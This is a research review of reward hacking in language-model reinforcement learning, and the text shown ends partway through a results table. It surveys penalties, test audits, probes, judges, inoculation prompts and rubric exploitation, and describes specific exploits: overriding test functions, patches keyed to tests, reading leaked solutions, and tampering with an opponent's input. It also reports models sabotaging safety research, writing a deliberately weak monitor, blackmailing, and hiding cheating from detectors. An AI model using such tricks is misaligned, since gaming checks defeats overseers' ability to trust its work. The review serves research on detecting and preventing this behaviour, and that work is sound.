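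For code, the equivalent would be a test suite that gets harder during training. Controlled comparisons with a suite that is strict from the start are hard to find, and the results for boxes may not carry over. Rewarding a loose box early can help the model learn because it is often a step towards a tight one, but a lookup table that passes three visible tests is not a step towards a working program. If lookup tables pass the early tests, the model may learn to write them before the harder tests arrive. Countdown-Code suggests that this risk is real, since reinforcement learning built on just a few examples of cheating in the fine-tuning data.

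## What do added penalties, better tests and changed training achieve?

A developer who finds a model gaming a rule can raise the threshold, add a penalty for the exploit, replace the tests with better ones, or change what training does with outputs that look like hacks. The last three differ a good deal in how much the developer must already know about the exploit.

### Penalties for known exploits

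Bin Tarek and Beheshti designed one penalty for each exploit of Zhang and colleagues' medical model, which gave answers away early and put its reasoning in the wrong place:

$$R_{total} = 1.0\,R_{binary} - 0.5\,P_{answer} - 0.3\,P_{structural}$$

R_binary is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. P_answer uses a small neural network to measure how similar the reasoning section is to phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity to the closest phrase is above a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. P_structural is a fixed penalty that applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

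At a similarity of 0.8, the penalty for giving the answer away is 0.4, so giving it away would have to raise the model's accuracy by 40 percentage points to be worthwhile. The penalty is therefore large enough, provided the program recognises the exploit.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two models with about 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from US medical licensing exams. They tested each model on 200 more exam questions and 200 health questions from a different test. The table gives accuracy, then the share of responses that showed either exploit, both in percent.

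| Model | Exam questions | Other health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, before training | 41 / 3 | 18 / 30 |
| Llama 3.2, no penalties | 41 / 11 | 20 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2, with penalties | 42 / 6 | 15 / 36 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 10 / 60 | 12 / 57 |
| Qwen2.5, no penalties | 34 / 23 | 19 / 45 |
| Qwen2.5, with penalties | 40 / 5 | 19 / 20 |

The penalties didn't reduce accuracy on the exam questions, and Qwen's hacking rate fell sharply on both tests. On the other health questions, Llama hacked more with the penalties and its accuracy fell by 5 points, though that is a difference of only 10 answers.

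In a separate comparison, the penalties reduced the share of responses with misplaced reasoning from 13% to 2%. Early answers occurred in at most 1% of responses even without the penalties, so the penalty for them could make little difference.

The hacking rates may also overstate the benefit, because they come from the same detectors that set the penalties. If a model learned to give the answer away in new words, as Zhang and colleagues' model did, its measured hacking rate would fall. In a survey, 15 people preferred the penalty-trained Llama's responses to the untrained model's more than five times as often as the reverse. But they didn't compare it with a model trained without the penalties, so the survey can't show that the penalties were the reason. (The penalty on surplus boxes in object detection is harder to avoid, because a model can't draw an extra box without changing the count.)

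### How many wrong programs do tests accept?

A good test suite rejects a wrong program whatever trick or mistake produced it, so its author doesn't need a list of exploits. But developers rarely know how many wrong programs their tests accept. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests and the developers' fix.

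Rajan showed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests and part of the real fix, and asked for patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. A program then ran each passing patch and the real fix on the same inputs. If their results differed, the task counted as hackable. Of the 49 tasks, 11 (22.4%) were hackable. One patch skipped the fix only when it detected a call from either of two particular test functions.

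The audit's first version reported 14 hackable tasks, but on three of them every passing "exploit" was the correct fix or equivalent to it. Arunkumar and colleagues, for example, still quote a figure of 28.5%.

The rate also depends on the attacker. With the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5, it averaged 57.8% over three runs. It was 32.0% when Sonnet 5.5 didn't see the real fix, which is closer to a policy's situation in training. Some of the differing patches may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes gives rates of 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the fix shown. All 49 tasks come from two projects, so these figures are not good estimates for SWE-bench Verified as a whole.

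Rajan also checked 873 patches from a coding agent's fine-tuning data. The developers had kept each patch because it passed its tests, but a language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One patch checked for the random numbers used in the test and looked up the answers in a table. Many of the others may be honest mistakes, but in Countdown-Code a hacking rate of 1.2% in the fine-tuning data was enough to corrupt several models.

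Hiding the tests seems to help. On two recent sets of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and Terminal-Bench-Science, Sonnet 5.5 found hacks on only 3 of 129 tasks, all after it had seen the tests. But it had only one or two attempts per task in each setting, and models make many more during reinforcement learning.

### Repairing the tests

Tests that block exploits are hard to write. Rajan had a language model write repair tests and ran them on the real fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the correct code failed 65. In a run without this check, a language model judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

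Stricter tests can reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its developers found that the new tests for 53 tasks required behaviour specific to the original fix, and they revised or removed those tests. The final tests still rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

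*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an unfair rejection in another collection of repair tasks. The instructions were to use a folder's name, and two coding agents correctly reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the original fix removed the ending, which the instructions didn't mention. A model can learn such a requirement only from the test or the original fix.

The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, which Rajan reports took engineers 404 hours. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining 642 tasks with Sonnet 5.5 and found hacks on 23 of them. In one, a security option was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but the patch rejected only the two arguments in the test. Rajan's pipeline produced a working test against the hacks on all 23 tasks, so tests can be repaired once someone has found a specific hack.

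### What harder tests did in training

An audit can show that a test suite accepts wrong programs, but not whether a model trained on it will learn to write more of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python exercises with two rewards. One used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other replaced them with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Each version had five seeds and 400 training steps.

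Before training, the study sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the model. It defined an exercise's *leakiness* as the share of solutions that failed the extra tests, counting only those that passed the original tests. If 10 solutions pass the original tests and 4 of those fail the extra ones, leakiness is 0.4. Measuring leakiness requires no knowledge of any exploit and, unlike the audit by Arunkumar and colleagues, no exact true reward.

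Leakiness predicted where training would reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On exercises the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The leaks were concentrated enough that repairing the tests for 18 exercises would have removed about half of them.

The extra tests made the reward more accurate, removing 8.37 percentage points of inflated training reward, but they hardly changed what the model could do. On separate problems, the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points higher than the model trained without them, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

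One reason is that the model didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed nearly flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share didn't grow over 800 steps in two other small models either. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so the undeserved rewards came from verifier error rather than reward hacking.

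Another reason is that some of those programs weren't wrong. A detailed check of 2,821 cases confirmed that the program was wrong in 47.57% of them. Causes of the other failures included faulty extra tests and time limits.

The result may not hold for larger models or for exploits that a model can use on every problem. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an experiment in which making half of the training verifiers too permissive lowered true performance by 7 points. Countdown-Code had an exploit that worked on every problem, and models learned to use it.

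### Detecting hacks during training

If a loophole is still open, training can penalise or discard outputs that look like hacks. In the 2026 workshop paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, Wong, Engels and Nanda compared these methods by training Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. The loophole was that the training program called a function named run_tests, which the model could replace by defining a function of the same name in its code.

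The untrained model used or attempted this exploit in only 0.09% of responses, or about one rollout every four or five steps at 256 rollouts per step. Training amplified the exploit within about 100 steps. By the end, about 79% of the model's responses to separate problems passed only the model's own tests.

The first experiments used three seeds per setting. With a ground-truth detector, penalizing hacks kept hacking at about 0%, and discarding them kept it at 0.9%. Both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With less accurate detectors, penalties prevented hacking more reliably, but discarding did less harm to performance. At the same detector accuracy, models trained by discarding hacks had a solve rate that averaged 2.3 percentage points higher than that of models trained with penalties.

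The researchers also tried two realistic detectors. The first was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Used as a penalty, it kept hacking at 0% in all three runs, although it was only about 80% accurate. The second was a language model that judged each response. It also limited hacking when used as a penalty, but when the researchers used it to discard responses, two of three runs learned the exploit. Models trained with the judge also solved fewer problems.

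*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the work with ten seeds per setting and got worse results. Most runs now learned to hack despite a penalty from a probe or a judge. The model's ability to solve the problems barely changed with training and remained far below that of a model trained without the loophole.

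The larger number of seeds is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that the first probe was trained on examples of test tampering, including this exploit, while the new one was trained on more general examples. The good early result therefore depended on knowing the exploit in advance.

### Why the same accuracy can give different results

A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. Wong and colleagues compared the real detectors with simulated ones that made errors at random. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real detectors of the same or higher accuracy. During training, the model learned to write hacks that the real detectors missed.

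The effect of random errors is easy to calculate. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing its tests, and a flagged response loses 3. With a 90% accurate detector, the average reward for hacking is

$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

If the model solves a share p of the problems when it tries honestly, its average reward is

$$0.5 + 3p - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.2 + 3p$$

Wong and colleagues estimate that p was about 35% when hacking began to spread, which gives an honest attempt an average reward of 1.25. But even with a 90% accurate detector, hacking still earns more on problems that the model solves less than 20% of the time, so the detector can protect easy problems and leave hard ones exposed. With a 70% accurate detector, that threshold rises to 60%.

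A larger penalty makes hacking less rewarding, but it can also damage training. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the detector's score, 40% of runs ended with the model solving less than half as many problems as before training. Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking.

Wong and colleagues then tried a better design on two other tasks, with a lower threshold for flagging responses, easier training examples and a more capable judge. In the first task, a model answered medical questions and could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Hacking fell by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that loophole, with no loss of performance. In the second, a model wrote biographies and gained reward by inventing details. The original judge had no effect on hacking in this task, but the improved judge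 reduced it by 86.2 points, while an improved probe reduced it by only 9. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance.

### When hacking changes other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to hack affects a model's other behaviour. Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks and trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks it knew were exploitable. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in other ways. These included sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues, according to the researchers, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

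According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour, although nobody had trained it to do so.

The most reliable remedy Anthropic tested was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) explains that the models still hacked but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. Strict instructions not to hack had the opposite effect, according to the title of The Decoder's report. This is probably because a model rewarded for hacking against instructions also learns to ignore instructions, while a model with permission to hack is still following them.

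Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at possible hacks. By the end of training, the runs that learned to hack did so almost 100% of the time. They then measured misbehaviour with simulated conversations and two longer scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Hacking clearly raised the misbehaviour scores, but with inoculation prompts the scores were about the same as for models that had never learned to hack.

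Permission to hack had to be in the prompt to reduce misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models given neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt.

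The evidence for inoculation is mixed. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. The method may also hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples with an inoculation prompt. The models behaved well on standard questions, but some of the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the training prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, both of which make the training more like reinforcement learning.

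Inoculation sometimes limits the hacking itself. During training, Khalifa and colleagues told two models exactly how to override the puzzle's test function, and both did so nearly 100% of the time. The hacking almost stopped once the researchers removed that instruction from the prompt. In the first experiments with Qwen3-4B, results varied widely, and some inoculated models hacked heavily without the prompt. A prompt that described the loophole gave the best protection but also reduced performance the most.

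### How much must a developer know in advance?

| Fix | Knowledge of the exploit | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Composite penalty | Its exact form | A program that recognises it |
| More or hidden tests | None | A reliable account of correct behaviour |
| Protecting the test code | What the model can change | Control of the software around the tests |
| Detector during training | A general description, or examples | Accuracy that lasts through training |
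| Inoculation prompt | That hacking may occur, or the exact loophole | Control of the training prompts |
| Easier problems | None | An estimate of how often the model succeeds |

A detector works much better when it is trained on examples of the actual exploit. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three runs in which the model had learned to overwrite the tests. They then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, and the model did not learn to hack in any of them. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds. But a developer who already has such examples could prevent this exploit without a detector, by stopping the model's code from replacing the test function.

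General detectors and easier problems are more useful against loopholes nobody has found yet. When Wong and colleagues mixed in enough easier problems to raise the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This fits the reward calculation above, since honest attempts earn more on easier problems. Extending the runs with easier problems from 400 to 800 steps changed the results only slightly, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

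## Does exploitation move elsewhere when a rule is improved?

When a developer fixes a rule that a policy was gaming, exploitation may fall, or it may move to something the improved rule still doesn't check (displacement). The policy may also trade some of one measured quality for more of another. For example, Vision-R1's tighter thresholds produced closer-fitting boxes but lower recall. This kind of trade isn't reward hacking, because the developers can see both numbers and decide whether to accept it.

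The training reward can rise in all of these cases, so we can't tell them apart from the reward alone. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), whether a rising reward comes with falling correctness depends on the current policy. This mismatch can therefore start or stop partway through training, and a single test at the end may miss it.

Counting the old exploit can't show whether exploitation ended or moved elsewhere, because the count drops in both cases. Researchers need a measure of quality that plays no part in training, stays the same throughout, and covers more than the rule does. The ideal is an exact true reward, like the one Arunkumar and colleagues built for their authorization task. In object detection, researchers can use precision and recall on separate photographs. Both rose under the penalty on surplus boxes, so exploitation did fall there. For open-ended writing, the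 best available measure is usually a stronger judge.

### Better grading of the same checklist

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the closest controlled test of displacement. The test is indirect because a language model, called the verifier, grades the outputs instead of a fixed program. The rubric is fixed and lists weighted criteria for each prompt. A medical rubric might require the response to list at least three symptoms or recommend seeing a doctor. The verifier marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met.

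The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), with otherwise identical settings. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) independently graded responses on the same criteria, and its grades were not used in training.

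To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Here w is the weight of criterion k for prompt i. N is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion at checkpoint t but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the policy newly earns credit for ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%.

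| Training verifier | Agreement with panel before training, medical / science (%) | Exploitation rate, medical (%) | Exploitation rate, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 83 / 76 | rises from 39 to 65 | rises from 63 to 75 |
| Strong | 92 / 92 | 15–21, no upward trend | 19–28, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem wasn't limited to small models. Results on HealthBench, an outside test that uses medical conversations and criteria written by physicians, were consistent with this. The weak-verifier model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, while the strong-verifier model finished at 0.316.

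Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger verifier reduces exploitation without eliminating it. The reduction is clear, but the remaining wrong credits are harder to interpret. Ordinary grading errors would also produce some at every checkpoint, and a flat rate does not suggest that the policy was learning to cause them. The panel makes mistakes too, and in medicine its members matched human experts about as well as the strong verifier did.

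The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the verifier gave full credit to a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These shares barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both verifiers, although the weak one gave about seven times as many wrong credits. Better grading therefore reduced each kind of error instead of replacing one with another.

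They found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. The policy answers each prompt with the rubric included, and the log-probability it assigns to that answer is then compared with and without the rubric. The average difference per token approaches zero as the policy learns to answer the same way without the rubric as with it. This measure followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, it stalled or reversed partway through training, while the training reward gave no sign that training should stop.

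### Judges with and without the checklist

Even a perfect verifier can only enforce what the rubric contains. To test what training did to everything else, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the one trained by the strong verifier. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges compared the responses without the rubric, they preferred the *original* on 78.4%. They also rated each response from 1 to 7:

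| Quality | Original | Trained with strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, probably because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% depended on the absence of errors or other faults. In a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, nine for content and one for accuracy, adding three paragraphs that satisfy two more content criteria but introduce a false statement would still raise the reward by 0.1.

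The results fit this account. The trained model met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, but its rate on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. For a given prompt, longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria, but length was unrelated to how many absence criteria they met. This evidence is correlational. The researchers didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric, and they ran each setting only once.

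The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either, because they were prompted to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it counts against the trained model's style. The gap was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points and the judges without the rubric preferred the original on 57% of the prompts for which both methods gave a clear winner.

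The qualities that the rubric didn't check got worse under both verifiers, but less so under the strong one. This suggests that better grading did not shift the policy from fooling the verifier to exploiting gaps in the rubric, since that shift should have made those qualities suffer more under the strong verifier. In the comparison of all four runs, which gives slightly different figures from the table, the overall rating without the rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak medical verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak verifier and 2.8 times with the strong one.

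### Changing the checklist at every step

A model can rely on exploiting a criterion that counts toward the reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this less reliable by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, with a new selection at every step. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

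GPT-4o-mini graded the training outputs, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. If the stronger judge were too harsh by a constant amount, that couldn't explain the decline, because it would lower every score equally, but errors that change as the policy changes could.

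Dropout, which removed about half of the criteria, raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit came from a slower decline. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Late in training, the model trained without dropout filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of its science answers reached the length limit.

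Two variations help explain the result. Many rubrics contain near-duplicates, so removing one criterion can leave another that rewards the same shortcut. Removing similar criteria together worked better for every model size and in both domains. Giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because the policy was learning to game those criteria. Each setting was run only once, so the small differences in the medical domain could be due to chance.

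### How a new exploit takes hold

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted exploits to see when a policy would find them. One judge graded each response against its rubric. A second judge checked for a single irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The features were particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the bonus began to drive training.

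The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each rewarded feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, it had not learned the exploit by the end of training. The researchers suspect the rewarded feature was too rare there and that longer training might have changed the result.

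When a feature took hold depended on whether it tended to occur in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, where a value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. In the health runs, friendly closings had a ratio of 1.02 and took hold at step 68, while self-praise had a ratio of 0.57 and took hold at step 460. Training that rewards good answers also reinforces the features that usually accompany them, and it delays features that accompany poor answers.

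Once the model had found an exploit, how quickly it spread seemed to depend on how reliably the model could produce the feature. The three-part format was the only exploit that spread slowly, and the model managed it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

To detect exploits, the researchers built an agent that reads the training logs without seeing the separate scores. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what has changed and searches for the step at which the change began. Its estimates of that step were off by 20 steps on average. A monitor that judged samples from each step separately missed the exploit in three of the six runs, probably because self-praise at the end of one answer doesn't look suspicious until one notices that every answer now ends that way. All six runs contained an exploit, so these results don't measure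 false alarms.

### The case that exploitation always moves

A finite rule leaves something unchecked, and almost any imperfect proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this into a prediction about effort. In their model, an output has N qualities, the evaluation measures K of them, and the policy divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. It acts as if quality i had the weight

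$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if quality } i \text{ is measured} \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

Here w_i is the quality's true importance, r_i is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives behaviour. The unmeasured qualities always lose the most weight relative to their importance. Wang and Huang prove that these qualities never get more effort than they should, and normally get less. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of finite evaluation, and that better engineering can't remove it.

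In their model, improving a rule can draw effort away from an unmeasured quality and still raise total quality. Suppose three qualities are equally important, every r and w is 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If the reward measures only the first quality, the policy divides its effort 67%, 17% and 17%. If the developers add a check for the second, the split becomes 44%, 44% and 11%. The unmeasured third quality loses effort, which is displacement, but total quality rises from 1.63 to 1.67, out of a possible 1.73. The proof supports the claim that something will always be neglected, but it doesn't follow that improving the rule is futile.

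The result also depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed budget. Training can make a policy more capable, so an unmeasured quality can improve even while its share of the effort falls. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion shrinks when unmeasured qualities depend on the same work as measured ones, and that the result doesn't apply when the evaluation covers everything, as a formal proof checker might. They report no experiments, but they expect coverage to get worse for agents with many tools, because the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

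*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that exploitation does move elsewhere. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write strategies for 72 simulated settings with written regulations, in areas such as finance and immigration. Whenever the model found a loophole, the system added a patch that banned it, but the model kept finding subtler ones. In 32 settings based on real regulations with their later amendments removed, it rediscovered 61% of the loopholes those amendments had closed. The same model without this training found 43% when the researchers prompted it repeatedly with the growing list of patches.

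This is indirect evidence about rule-based rewards, because the regulations are prose and a language model simulates the outcomes. The design also encourages the model to look for a new loophole after each patch, since a strategy earns nothing if it violates a patch and earns extra if it beats the best score so far. Ordinary training gives no such bonus for novelty.

Exploitation does move elsewhere in ordinary training, though. This happened when Zhang and colleagues penalised early answers, and when Yoon and colleagues tried to discourage empty replies and got repetitive ones instead. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide it.

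### The case that displacement needs somewhere to go

An unchecked quality becomes an exploit only once the policy happens to find it and gains reward from it. EleutherAI's experiments and the two planted exploits that never became established both show that a gap in a rule can go unused for an entire training run.

Hacking may also depend on how many prompts share the same gap in the verifier. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trains on 64 prompts, each with one wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer. The verifier's error rate therefore stays constant, but the sharing can either suppress or amplify hacking.

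Closing common exploits has also improved true performance, as the surplus-box penalty did. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared the behavior of 13 already-trained models before and after exploits were closed, using tasks that require several steps and tools. In the ordinary environment, models could read the grader's files or fake the results of earlier steps. Thaman then restricted file access, protected the grading code and verified each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

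A program that the models could not access recomputed the right answers, so faked results did not count as successes. Copied answers did count in the ordinary environment, but the success rate barely changed once copying became impossible, which suggests that models then mostly did the work themselves. However, Thaman's rules for spotting exploits may miss new kinds of exploit. The experiment also involved no training, so no policy had thousands of attempts to find exploits that remained in the stronger environment.

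Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested the checks much harder in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. One model attacks a task's tests, a second patches whatever worked, and a legitimate solution is run to confirm that honest work still passes. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or runs out of rounds. The researchers then gave a stronger model a list of publicly known exploits to try.

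On KernelBench, where a model must write fast code for graphics processors, the exploits' success rate fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. KernelBench tasks share one testing program, so a patch for one protects them all, whereas each Terminal Bench task has its own tests and weaknesses. Blocking one trick can also leave others available within the same task. In a similar command-line task from another collection, which asked for a virtual display, agents passed by installing fake packages, starting a fake process or replacing the program that reports the display's settings.

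Even the KernelBench result covers only the exploits that someone tried. One attacker that could read the testing code slowed down the reference program used to measure speedup, and got credit for a 93,862-fold improvement. In 49 attempts on the same task, attackers that couldn't read the code never found this trick. A model with more information or skill can thus find an exploit that another model misses.

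Whether exploitation moves also depends on how much harder the fix makes honest work. Thaman made the tasks harder, with more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, but left the same exploits open. The typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Prime Intellect's stricter conditions had a similar effect. Progressive tightening also makes honest work harder, so it risks increasing exploitation unless the policy is already close to meeting the new threshold honestly.

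## How often do current models still game automatic checks?

Released models still game automatic checks, at rates from under 1% to nearly 100% depending on the model, the task and the wording of the instructions. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a small model on a reward they controlled. Outsiders can't see how a company trained a released model, so they give the model tasks it could cheat on and count how often it does.

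Impossible tasks make cheating easy to count. The benchmark ImpossibleBench takes ordinary programming problems and changes one expected value in the visible tests, so every correct program fails and a program that passes has almost certainly cheated. Researchers can also plant a loophole and automatically record whether the model uses it. Reviewing transcripts of ordinary test runs can reveal cheating that nobody anticipated, but it depends on the judgement of people or other models.

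### Planted loopholes

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games. Besides making moves, the model can list, read and write files. In single-player games, a hidden file may hold the answer, or the game's source code may contain an exploitable bug. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions, and another lets the model insert text into what the opponent reads. Every command passes through the environment, so a program can detect each exploit without a judge.

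The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model used each loophole. A run is three games in a row, with the model's memory carried over from one game to the next.

| Model | Hidden answer | Bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Edits opponent's input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
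| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |

The averages hide large differences between loopholes. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer but exploited bugs in 28% of runs, while Gemini rarely exploited bugs but was by far the most likely to edit its opponent's input. The bug rates are based on only about 25 runs per model, because only five games contain a bug, so a difference of 8 percentage points is two runs.

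In further experiments with five models, hacking mostly increased as the puzzles got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models but didn't eliminate them. Three models also played ten games of Wordle in a row. They often took several games to find the hidden answer, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. The reference solution and the tests were in a folder the model could open, as if left there by accident, and a monitor recorded any access. Five models tried every task with five different instructions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model accessed the files.

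| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | There may be a leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
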